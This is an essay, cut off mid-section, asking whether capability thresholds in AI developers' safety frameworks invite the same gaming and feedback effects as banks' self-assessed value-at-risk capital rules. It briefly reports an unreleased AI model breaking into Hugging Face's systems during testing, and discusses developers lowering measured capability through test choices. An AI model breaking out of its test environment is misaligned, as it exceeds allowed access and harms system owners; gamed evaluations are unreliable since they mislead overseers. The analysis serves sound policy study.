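# Can capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks create the risk they are meant to control?

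## What are capability thresholds, and why compare them with bank rules?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said in advance that it will add stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to guide someone without specialist training through making a biological weapon. Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first framework in September 2023. Several of its main competitors followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents.

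Bank regulators have used a similar arrangement for longer. From 1996, international rules let banks estimate the risk of some of their own holdings, and the estimate determined how much of the owners' money had to be available to cover losses. Some economists objected that banks would change their behavior in response to such a rule, and that this would change the risk. In *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation*, Daníelsson (2003) argued that the rule could make individual banks and the whole banking system less safe. An AI developer is in a similar position when it tests its own model and then pays for the safeguards the result requires.

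### From a threat to a safeguard

A framework links a threat, such as biological weapons, to a threshold, then to an evaluation, a determination and finally a safeguard.

The work starts with threat modelling, in which a developer and outside specialists set out how a model might contribute to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large developers in this industry body, gives the example of novices attempting a biological attack. Experts may believe that such people lack practical laboratory skill, in which case a model that could supply it would remove an obstacle.

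A capability threshold describes a feared ability in words. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, one threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background, but does not define "significantly" with a number. It concedes that AI is developing too fast for it to specify yet, in much detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Deciding whether a particular test score meets the written description therefore takes a good deal of judgement.

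A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, to judge whether it has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches, which differ in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they give. In the one that needs the fewest resources, the developer compares the new model with an older one on standard sets of questions. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can stop there. A bottleneck assessment tests directly for the missing skill, for example by checking whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a core sequence of the steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

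All of these depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts or extra training. A model can have an ability and still score low because it refuses a question or the tester prompts it badly. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's change log that some of its evaluations from the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

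The results go to people at the developer, who formally judge which side of the threshold the model falls on. This judgement is called the determination. At Anthropic, staff experts draft a report on the risks, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

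OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the opposite result for another model that September. In *Path to Astra*, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The consequences of a determination depend on the framework. For the biological threshold quoted above, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security measures. OpenAI has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches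 "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

### Capability, risk and compute

People easily confuse capability thresholds with two other kinds of threshold in AI policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the three by what each measures.

A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider faces stricter duties. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

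A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Older industries have many. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage.

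Capability thresholds fall between these. Developers can test an ability more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and an ability is a better proxy for harm than an amount of computation. It is still a proxy, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how many people want to do damage. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

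One argument they list against risk thresholds is that such limits may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates of risk. The same objection seems to apply to capability thresholds, as long as the company that faces the consequences also runs the tests.

### Which developers have frameworks, and what the law requires

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA use capability thresholds. Fewer companies have published frameworks than have promised to. Sixteen made that promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. The most common threats in the frameworks are help with biological weapons,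 cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could bring on the other dangers faster.

These documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Since February it has also presented the thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside its own plans. OpenAI's framework was in its second version when METR made its comparison in December 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practice of writing structured safety arguments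 before continuing large training runs. Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", had reached version 3.0 of its framework by December 2025.

The three companies word their biological thresholds differently, which affects what a test must show. OpenAI's "High" level applies if the model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline that has no generative AI. In its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline of this kind prevents a competitor's release from making a new model look harmless by comparison.

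Legislators have begun to turn the frameworks into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. Under the clauses reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses where those thresholds lie. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, commit to defining measurable tiers of systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act.

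### How bank capital works

A bank funds its loans and investments mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. The rest is its capital, which comes from its owners through share purchases and retained profit. Capital absorbs losses. A bank with $100 million in loans and $8 million of capital can lose $5 million and still repay every depositor, but it can't if it loses $10 million. But bankers tend to regard capital as expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do and a bank that must hold more capital against each loan can make fewer loans. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital that banks must hold.

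The international minimum goes back to two bank failures, Herstatt in Germany in 1974 and Banco Ambrosiano in Italy in 1982, which showed national supervisors that they needed to coordinate. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of such supervisors, produced its first common rules in 1988. As Daníelsson recounts, this Accord set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets. Each asset's value was multiplied by a risk weight, a percentage based on its estimated risk, before the 8% applied. A $100 loan to an ordinary company had a weight of 100% and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage had a weight of 50% and needed $4. The Committee set these weights itself, and they were crude because a loan to a sound company counted the same as a loan to a shaky one.

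In 1996 the Committee amended the Accord so that banks could use internal models for market risk, the risk of loss from movements in the prices of things like shares, bonds and currencies. An internal model is a bank's own risk model, approved by its supervisor and used to set its capital requirement. The standard output of such a model is value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. For a probability of 1% and a period of one day, VaR is the smallest amount v for which

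P(loss over one day > v) ≤ 0.01.

If v is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more. Banks also estimate v from past prices, so it tends to be low after periods when prices moved little.

Basel II extended the approach to credit risk (borrowers failing to repay) and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or failed systems). The Committee was still drafting it when Daníelsson wrote, and adopted it in 2004. Under Basel II, a bank's required capital would depend directly on its measured riskiness. Smaller banks could keep using standard weights, while larger banks could choose to use their own models if supervisors approved and reviewed them.

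Suppose a bank has $1 billion of company loans. At a risk weight of 100%, it needs $80 million of capital. If the bank's own model then lowers its estimate of the risk and the weight falls to 60%, risk-weighted assets drop to $600 million and required capital to $48 million, although the borrowers have not changed. The bank can pay the spare $32 million to shareholders, or it can keep the full $80 million and expand its lending to about $1.67 billion. If it then loses 5% of the amount lent, a bank that kept its original loans and capital loses $50 million and survives, while the bank that expanded loses $83 million, more than all its capital. Losses on that scale are less likely if the lower estimate is right, but if it is wrong, the rule has allowed the bank to grow because of an error.

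Economists have three terms for what can go wrong here. Endogenous risk is risk that people inside a system create or amplify by their actions, including their responses to rules and measurements. In Daníelsson's example, people who take umbrellas because rain is forecast don't change the chance of rain, no matter how many of them do it. But when investors read that markets have become riskier and all sell to protect themselves, they move prices and so change the risk. A rule is procyclical if it tends to loosen while risk builds up and tighten once harm has begun. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target.

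### What the two arrangements share

Banks with internal models and AI developers with safety frameworks both make the measurements that determine their own burdens. A bank may have to hold more capital, while a developer may have to use more computing power and staff time, delay its work and accept that its filters will wrongly refuse some requests. These burdens can be large. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%, and the company also paused one type of training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI took these steps after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, so the threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI later placed Astra above the Critical threshold, which shows that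 an incentive to find less capability does not always determine the result.

The comparison is inexact in some ways. A supervisor must approve a bank's model before the bank can use it to set capital, whereas the threshold clause in SB 53 leaves the developer to define the thresholds and assess its own models against them. A bank's capital requirement also changes gradually with its risk estimate. A capability threshold works more like a step, since a result just below it may require nothing extra and a result just above it may cause months of delay, which would concentrate any pressure on close cases. Errors could also go unnoticed for much longer, because a bank can check its VaR against actual profits and losses every trading day, while a developer has no comparable record of biological attacks for checking a judgement about biological weapons.

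If the likeness holds despite this, it gives reason to suspect four effects. First, developers may optimise against the metric, coming to choose tests, prompts or training methods that lower the measured capability without reducing the danger. Second, a company under competition may loosen its safeguards because it reasons that its model's marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the dangers that rival models and other tools already create, is small. Third, developers who work from similar threat models and tests may have the same blind spots and all miss a danger at once. Fourth, a result below the threshold may create false assurance, making a company, its customers or a government more confident than the evidence supports, so that they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

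## How can a risk limit make markets riskier?

Danielsson and Shin (2002) argued in *Endogenous Risk* that endogenous risk does more damage in financial markets than outside shocks such as earthquakes. They wrote that this risk appears wherever people react to their surroundings and change them by reacting.

Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge over the Thames that opened on 10 June 2000 and within moments swayed so violently that some walkers clung to the rails. It was then closed for more than 18 months. A person walking pushes slightly sideways with each step. The engineers had presumably assumed that these pushes would cancel out in a crowd, since the odds of a thousand people falling into step by chance look close to zero. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made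 them adjust again, and this continued after the gust had passed. With enough people on the bridge, walking in step was close to certain. Later tests found that extra walkers made little difference up to a critical number of 156, but ten more increased the wobble sharply.

Danielsson and Shin thought that risk managers in finance were repeating the engineers' mistake. Standard methods treat a market like a roulette wheel, whose odds a gambler can learn from past spins. Trading is closer to poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. In ordinary conditions the error is harmless, since traders have different views and their trades largely cancel out. It becomes serious when many traders hold the same assets and have to sell at the same time, and risk management exists mainly for times like that.

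### Three episodes of forced selling

Much of the trouble in the stock market crash of October 1987 came from a technique for limiting losses called portfolio insurance. A fund can limit its losses by buying a put option, the right to sell shares later at a fixed price, but such options existed only for well-established markets and short periods. Many funds therefore imitated an option by selling some shares after every fall in price and buying after every rise. Daníelsson and Shin gave a figure of around $100 billion for the money in formal programs of this kind, about 3% of the market's value, while Daníelsson later gave a range of $60 billion to $90 billion.

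Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. The funds' formulas required roughly $12 billion of sales over those days, but the funds managed to sell only about $4 billion, so they still had a lot to sell when trading opened on Monday the 19th. Much of the stock market then stopped working. Portfolio insurance needed buyers, and it failed because so many funds were using it.

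The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) got into trouble in 1998 by a similar route. It bought bonds with relatively high yields, sold short others that usually moved with them, and waited for the prices to converge. This was so profitable that other funds and the trading desks of big investment banks copied it. Their trades narrowed the price gaps, and quiet markets encouraged everyone to borrow more to keep up profits. In July the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its own bond arbitrage desk. As traders closed their positions, prices moved against everyone who still held similar ones, and lenders demanded more collateral (a margin call), which forced more traders to sell. Russia then defaulted on its debt. Danielsson and Shin argued that a collapse was bound to happen eventually because so many borrowers were in the same trades, even though earlier price data made it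 look extremely unlikely.

The dollar's fall against the yen that October followed the same pattern. Investors had borrowed yen at low Japanese interest rates to buy dollar assets, which was profitable as long as the dollar held its value. When it weakened, they had to buy yen to repay their loans, which drove the yen up further. On 7 and 8 October the dollar dropped from 131 yen to 112 before recovering to 119. It lost roughly 15% against the yen over that week but less than 2% against the German mark, which suggests a rush out of one popular trade more than a general loss of confidence in the dollar.

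### How a VaR limit turns a loss into a sale

A bank that manages its trading by value-at-risk also has to sell after prices fall. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, write the rule as a requirement that a bank's equity cover a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of its gains and losses. For a bank with one risky asset, this means

k × σ × D ≤ V.

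Here D is the value of the position, V is the bank's equity, and σ is the asset's volatility, the standard deviation of its percentage price changes over the period in question. The constant k sets how cautious the rule is. If price changes follow a bell curve, a k of 2.33 corresponds to a VaR with a probability of 1%. The largest position the bank may hold is therefore

D = V / (kσ),

and its highest permitted leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, is 1/(kσ). A fall in prices reduces V, and if it comes with turbulence it also raises σ, so the limit tightens for two reasons at once.

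Suppose a bank has equity of 10, k is 2.5 and measured volatility is 2%. It may hold a position of 10 / (2.5 × 0.02) = 200, and it borrows 190 to do so. The market then swings more widely, which raises measured volatility to 4%, and ends 1% lower. The bank has lost 2, so it has equity of 8 and a position worth 198. Its limit is now 8 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 80.

| Stage | Equity | Measured volatility | Largest position |
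|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 10 | 2% | 200 |
| After a 1% fall, if volatility had not changed | 8 | 2% | 160 |
| After a 1% fall, with volatility doubled | 8 | 4% | 80 |
| After a further 2% fall, if the bank has not yet sold | about 4 | 4% | about 40 |

The bank has to sell 118 of its 198. The lost equity accounts for only 38 of that, and the higher volatility estimate accounts for the other 80. The bank could keep the whole position by raising about 12 in new equity, but that is more than its remaining equity, and few banks can raise money quickly in a falling market.

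A sale of this size pushes the price down. Every other bank with the same asset, including those that were comfortably within their limits the day before, then takes a loss and records another large price movement. Some of them now have to sell too. If the price falls a further 2%, the permitted position of a bank that was slow to act halves again, as the last line of the table shows.

A lower price normally attracts buyers, which stops the fall. But a bank at its limit can't buy, and *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) points out that when a bank's capital is low, a lower price leads it to sell. That leaves only investors without such limits to buy, and they may want a large discount before they take on so much at once.

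The limit also rises when measured volatility falls. If a quiet year brings volatility down to 1%, the bank with equity of 10 is allowed to hold 400. Its purchases help push prices up, which adds to its equity and raises the limit further.

### What the models prove

The example takes the rise in volatility as given, but a complete theory has to explain it. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand worked on this for about a decade. In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (2004), they simulated the same market with and without risk regulation. With regulation, prices were lower, assets were harder to sell and volatility was higher, most of all during crises. Related simulations in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* also produced deeper and longer price slumps.

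The traders in the 2004 model learned about risk only from past prices, whereas real banks might allow for the effects of one another's limits. In 2009, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand presented a model in which banks understand the market and forecast volatility correctly, and the feedback still occurred. They describe risk in this model as "the fixed point of the mapping from perceived risk to actual risk".

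Suppose that all the banks expect a certain level of volatility. That expectation and their capital determine how much each bank may hold. As prices move, the banks buy and sell to stay at their limits, and this trading amplifies or dampens those movements, which changes the actual volatility. If it differs from what the banks expected, they revise their expectation and trade differently. In equilibrium, expected and actual volatility are equal. This level of volatility is a fixed point, meaning a value that the mapping from expected to actual volatility leaves unchanged. The banks' forecast is then correct, partly because they acted on it.

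To solve this exactly, the 2011 paper makes strong assumptions. Banks care only about expected profit over the next moment, and the VaR limit is the one thing that holds them back. The other participants are "value investors", such as households and pension funds, who buy more when the price falls. Outside shocks come from shifts in these investors' demand and always have the same average size. The interest rate is fixed. With one risky asset, equilibrium volatility is then

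σ(V) = s · x · e^(−x) · Ei(x), with x = k²δ / V,

where V is now the capital of all banks together, s is the volatility that the outside shocks would cause on their own, δ reflects the size of the value-investor sector, and Ei is a standard mathematical function called the exponential integral.

In the 2013 chapter's illustration, s is 40% a year, k is 5 and δ is 0.5. The outside shocks stay the same size throughout and would produce volatility of 40% on their own. When bank capital is 12.5, volatility is only about 28%, because banks with capital to spare absorb some of the shocks. As capital shrinks, volatility passes 40% at a capital of around 9 and peaks near 59% at around 4. If the banks lose all their capital, volatility returns to 40%, because no one is left who has to sell.

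In the later model, two otherwise unrelated assets also start to fall together when banks are short of capital, because the same banks own both and sell both. A bank that had spread its money across such assets would lose much of the protection it expected from diversifying.

This proves less about regulation than it may seem to. The model deliberately leaves out every other reason for selling, so it can't show how large the effect of VaR limits is compared with that of margin calls or fear. The 2013 chapter compares two simulated price paths, one with a larger rise and a bigger crash, but they come from a market with VaR-limited banks and a market with no banks. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the same banks would have done without a limit. The 2004 simulations do compare traders with and without a limit, but they use the less sophisticated traders.

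### Why measured risk is lowest while danger builds

Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, calls the risk a model forecasts "perceived risk" and the underlying danger "actual risk", and argues that the two usually move in opposite directions. During a bubble, prices rise steadily with small daily movements, so a model that estimates volatility from recent prices forecasts falling risk. The day after the crash, it forecasts very high risk, although much of the danger has already turned into losses.

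The problem is more than a delay in measurement, because the VaR formula lets a bank hold more when measured volatility is low. At a measured volatility of 1%, the bank with equity of 10 may hold 400, and a price fall of 2.5% would wipe it out. At 4%, it may hold only 100 and could survive any fall smaller than 10%. So a bank that uses its whole limit is most fragile when measured volatility is lowest. This is harmful in the equilibrium model because low volatility today doesn't reliably mean small price movements tomorrow. The low volatility depends partly on the banks' own capital and disappears when they lose it.

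Others had reached similar conclusions without the mathematics. Andrew Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, suggested in 2000 that risk builds up in booms, as financial imbalances grow, and only becomes visible in recessions. The economist Hyman Minsky had argued earlier that long stability leads people to take the risks that end it. The years before the 2008 crisis fit this pattern well. Danielsson (2023) points out in *The Illusion of Control* that volatility and other common indicators were very low in 2003, when banks and the authorities believed they were safe and many of the decisions behind the crisis were being made or were still to come.

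Consulting several models would not have helped much either. In *Model risk of risk models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found that different models give similar readings in calm periods, but that their readings differ much more when markets are in distress. Agreement among models before a crisis is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Very large price movements are also far more common than simple models imply. The fall in American shares on the worst day of 1987 was about 20 standard deviations. Daníelsson calculates that if returns followed a bell curve with constant volatility, such a day would come once in 4 × 10^88 days, and a daily movement of five standard deviations about once in 10,000 years. About 30 movements of five standard deviations occurred between 1929 and 2003. Endogenous risk is one possible reason. In *Endogenous Extreme Events and the Dual Role of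 Prices*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011) show that rules which tie trading to measured risk can produce such extremes even when outside shocks follow a bell curve.

This theory is hard to apply because nobody can observe actual risk directly, and in some calm periods risk really is low. The theory gives a supervisor good reason to distrust a low risk estimate, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

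### Danielsson's corollary

Goodhart's law began in 1974 as the claim that a statistical relationship will break down once economic policymakers rely on it. Danielsson (2000) added a corollary for finance in *The Emperor has no Clothes*: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose."

In Danielsson's argument, a modeller estimates how prices behave using data from a period when investors were doing many different things. Banks then use the model to set limits, and a regulator may require them to. When volatility jumps, the banks all reach their limits together and sell the same assets. Prices now reflect this common response, which was absent from the data, so the model fails in the crisis the banks needed it for. Danielsson compares this with the economic models of the 1960s, which described how people had behaved under earlier policies and did badly in the 1970s, when people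 changed their behavior in response to new policies.

He gives the Russian crisis of 1998 as an example. Many institutions had similar models, estimated from several fairly quiet years, and regulation often gave them similar limits. When the crisis came, the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40. Under the formula above, that rise cuts the largest permitted position by 60%, even if the bank has not yet lost anything. Institutions moved from volatile assets to stable ones all at once.

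"Breaks down" is too strong as a general statement, and Danielsson himself accepts that the models are reliable in stable periods and that banks gain from using them internally. The models already had ordinary flaws. In his survey of daily forecasts from the 1990s, losses exceeded one widely used model's 1% VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as expected, depending on the asset. He was also testing the models at a level of risk that matters little for survival, since a bank should expect to lose more than its one-day 1% VaR two or three times a year. Supervisors have almost no data for checking estimates of once-in-a-decade losses.

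Regulation can also make the model worse before any crisis arrives. Daníelsson describes a study, on which he was one of the authors, of a bank that can choose between a fine and a coarse system for monitoring its risks. If the fine system is cheap enough, the bank prefers it when only its own managers will use the results. Once a regulator uses them too, the bank may switch to the coarse one. (Banks also found ways to report less risk than they had, which is the subject of the next section.)

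Only part of this carries over to AI. The selling loop does not, because it depends on prices that link every bank to every other. A model does not become more capable of helping with a biological attack because a rival's model failed a test. The corollary can still apply, since it requires only that the people whose behavior produced the evidence behave differently once the measurement has consequences for them. Test results have such consequences for AI developers.

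### Basel II and the business cycle

Basel II also tied capital requirements for ordinary lending to banks' own risk estimates. The feedback there is slower but could reach the whole economy. A loan's risk weight depends on how likely the bank thinks the borrower is to default, and those estimates tend to rise in a recession, when banks are also losing money.

The bank in the earlier example has $1 billion of company loans at a weight of 60% and exactly the $48 million of capital it needs. A recession costs it $10 million, leaving $38 million of capital and $990 million of loans. If the weight stays at 60%, this capital supports $792 million of loans, so the bank must cut its lending by about $200 million or find new capital. If the weight from its model rises to 90%, the capital supports only $528 million of loans, and the bank must cut more than $460 million unless it finds new capital.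 When many banks cut lending at the same time, companies that depend on credit fail, which makes the higher default estimates come true.

Samiri (2024), an economist at Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, describes the same combination. When expected defaults rise, a bank under a VaR constraint loses equity and also reduces its leverage, so its lending falls by more than the loss of equity alone can explain.

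Even with a fixed weight, the bank in the example has to contract somewhat, which was one of the regulators' replies. Crockett said in 2003 that procyclical behavior is endemic to finance and not just a product of rules. He added that Basel II set only minimum requirements, so banks could hold more capital in good times, and that they should use measures of credit risk that don't change with all short-term news. The size of the cut depends a good deal on the measure used. If the bank's weight had risen only to 70%, the necessary cut would have been about $310 million.

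Philippe Jorion, a finance scholar who wrote a standard text on VaR, went further and wrote in 2002 that there was no evidence that VaR-based risk management destabilises the financial system. He thought critics had offered no plausible alternative, given the cost of bank failures. Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported that its examiners saw banks calculating VaR in very different ways. Banks also differed in their customers, products and appetite for risk, and he believed models would never be the main influence on their decisions. A study of six large American banks gave him some support, finding that their daily trading revenues had an average correlation of only 12% between January 1998 and March 2000.

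Daníelsson replied that a two-year average is weak evidence about the few days when everyone sells. This is a fair answer to the correlation figure, since the theory predicts diversity in normal times. But it also means that most of the available data could not have counted against him. He complained that the supervisors had offered hardly any evidence, but he had no estimate of how much deeper Basel II would make a recession, and neither side had measured the effect.

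Some of the best evidence that banks behave as the theory requires comes from Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin's study of the balance sheets of the five big independent American investment banks of the time: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The banks' leverage rose in the quarters when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank. The opposite happens to a household with a mortgage. When the house gains value, the household's leverage falls, because the debt stays the same and the owner's share grows.

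The pattern is partly arithmetic. If a bank's equity doesn't change, it must borrow to add assets, so its leverage rises. But arithmetic doesn't explain why equity grew at a fairly steady rate while total assets rose and fell with the banks' willingness to borrow. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) connects this to measured risk. It finds that the leverage of such firms moves inversely with VaR, as the formula predicts, which implies that they cut borrowing heavily during downturns.

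Their explanation makes the finding weaker evidence against regulation. In their model, the contracts between a bank and its funders lead the bank to adjust its leverage to keep its probability of default constant. Banks might therefore behave procyclically even without Basel rules. A rule that ties required capital to the same measure would reinforce this behavior, but the balance sheets alone don't show by how much.

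### What limits prevent, and how much they cause

A limit on risk also sometimes does what its designers intended. *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Danielsson and Zigrand, 2007), co-written by one of the main critics of risk limits, makes the clearest theoretical case for this. It models an economy in which companies may suddenly need more cash from their shareholders to keep production going. Investors who have borrowed heavily to buy shares won't have the cash. Each investor is too small to affect the outcome and so ignores the danger, and together they may borrow so much that refinancing fails and the whole economy's output collapses. This can happen even though every investor is rational, because none of them bears the full cost of their own borrowing.

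A VaR limit stops regulated investors from building up the largest of these positions, which makes a collapse less likely. Unregulated investors end up with more of the risk, but prices adjust so that they also hold more safe assets to set against it. But the limit also makes prices more volatile and more correlated, and assets harder to sell. If every institution is under a limit, there may be no price at which anyone is allowed to buy what others must sell. Exempting some institutions avoids this.

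If both this model and the feedback theory are right, a risk limit would prevent some failures and worsen others. Whether the limit does more good than harm depends on quantities that neither theory supplies, such as how much banks would borrow without it and how many investors remain free to buy in a crisis.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive, because none of the three classic episodes clearly shows the effect of a regulatory limit. Danielsson (2000) says regulation played no direct role in 1987, when the funds had chosen portfolio insurance themselves. The role of portfolio insurance is also disputed. The economist Richard Roll objected that all the major stock markets crashed together, so an explanation specific to the United States could not be right. Danielsson answers that other markets follow American prices, and that daily data are too coarse to show which moved first.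 In 1998, LTCM and the yen borrowers were mainly responding to margin calls and their own losses. Danielsson thought there was "some evidence" that uniform regulatory limits had amplified that year's crisis, but wrote that it was not yet known whether regulation has this effect.

Regulators have at times acted as though risk limits make markets riskier. British life insurers had to pass a "resilience test" showing that they would remain solvent if the market fell by a further 25%. Danielsson and Shin recount that the authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the Financial Services Authority relaxed it in the summer of 2002, when share prices were falling again, so that insurers would not have to sell shares into the decline.

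## How did banks game their own risk models?

The feedback between VaR limits and prices can arise even when every bank estimates its risks honestly. But banks also had a reason to understate their risks, because a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed. Several studies have since found that banks did this, and that the ones with the least capital usually did it most.

### Hidden models

A bank normally knows more about its risk model than the supervisor who approves it. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) sets out a theory of how a bank might use this advantage. The bank has a fixed amount of equity and could plausibly defend any of several risk models, though it knows which one is right. It reports one to the supervisor, who sets the capital requirement to match, and then lends as much as its equity allows. A more optimistic model lowers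 the requirement, so the bank can lend more. The shareholders keep the profit on the extra loans, but if losses are large enough to ruin the bank, the deposit insurer bears part of them. To misreport, the bank has to persuade the supervisor, and it may make some bad decisions by relying on the wrong model. If the gain outweighs these drawbacks, the bank reports the optimistic model.

Colliard uses the term "hidden model" problem for cases where a bank misleads its supervisor by choosing a model that understates its risk. In ordinary model error, or model risk, the bank is mistaken. The two can look the same in the data because losses exceed the forecast in both cases, but better statistical methods help only when the bank has made a mistake. Colliard distinguishes them by checking whether the errors follow the bank's interests, since an honest error should be unrelated to how much the bank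 gains from it. Banks that choose their models strategically can be expected to report less risk when they are short of capital, when demand for loans is strong, when supervisors are lax, and on loans where a small change in the estimate saves a lot of capital.

The supervisor can restore honest reporting with a penalty that depends on later losses. Suppose the chance of low defaults is 95% for a safe bank and 70% for a risky one. Under the standard rules, which require no internal model, the safe bank would earn 10 and the risky bank 9. The supervisor lets any bank that reports the optimistic model keep 10.53 if defaults are low and nothing if they are high. The safe bank then expects 0.95 × 10.53 ≈ 10. A risky bank that pretended to be safe would expect only 0.70 × 10.53 ≈ 7.37, so it does better to report honestly and earn 9.

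The penalty is weaker if the two banks are harder to tell apart. If the risky bank's chance of low defaults is 90%, pretending to be safe is worth 9.47, and the bank will do it unless misreporting costs at least 0.47. In general, honesty requires

c ≥ π₁ × (p₂/p₁ − π₂/π₁),

where c is the cost of misreporting, p₁ and p₂ are the safe and the risky bank's chances of low defaults, and π₁ and π₂ are their earnings under the standard rules.

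Penalties fail altogether when the competing models give the same estimates for ordinary losses and differ only on extreme ones. A bank with an optimistic model holds little capital, so a loss large enough to expose the model also bankrupts the bank, and the supervisor can't then fine it. Colliard finds ways around this, but all of them are costly. The government could rescue only those failing banks that had reported high risk. It could require so much capital that even a bank with an optimistic model would survive the loss that exposed it. Or it could let banks that report high risk keep some extra profit.

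In the published version of the paper, Colliard (2019) gives a larger role to audits of the models. He adds that a national supervisor may tolerate a biased model because its aims may differ from those of an international one.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 let researchers compare risk estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks, including 45 large ones that adopted the model-based rules. These 45 banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans, while its other loans still had a fixed risk weight. For both kinds of loan, the bank reported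 the borrower's probability of default within a year. This probability depends on the borrowing company, not the terms of the loan, so all lenders to the same company should arrive at roughly the same figure.

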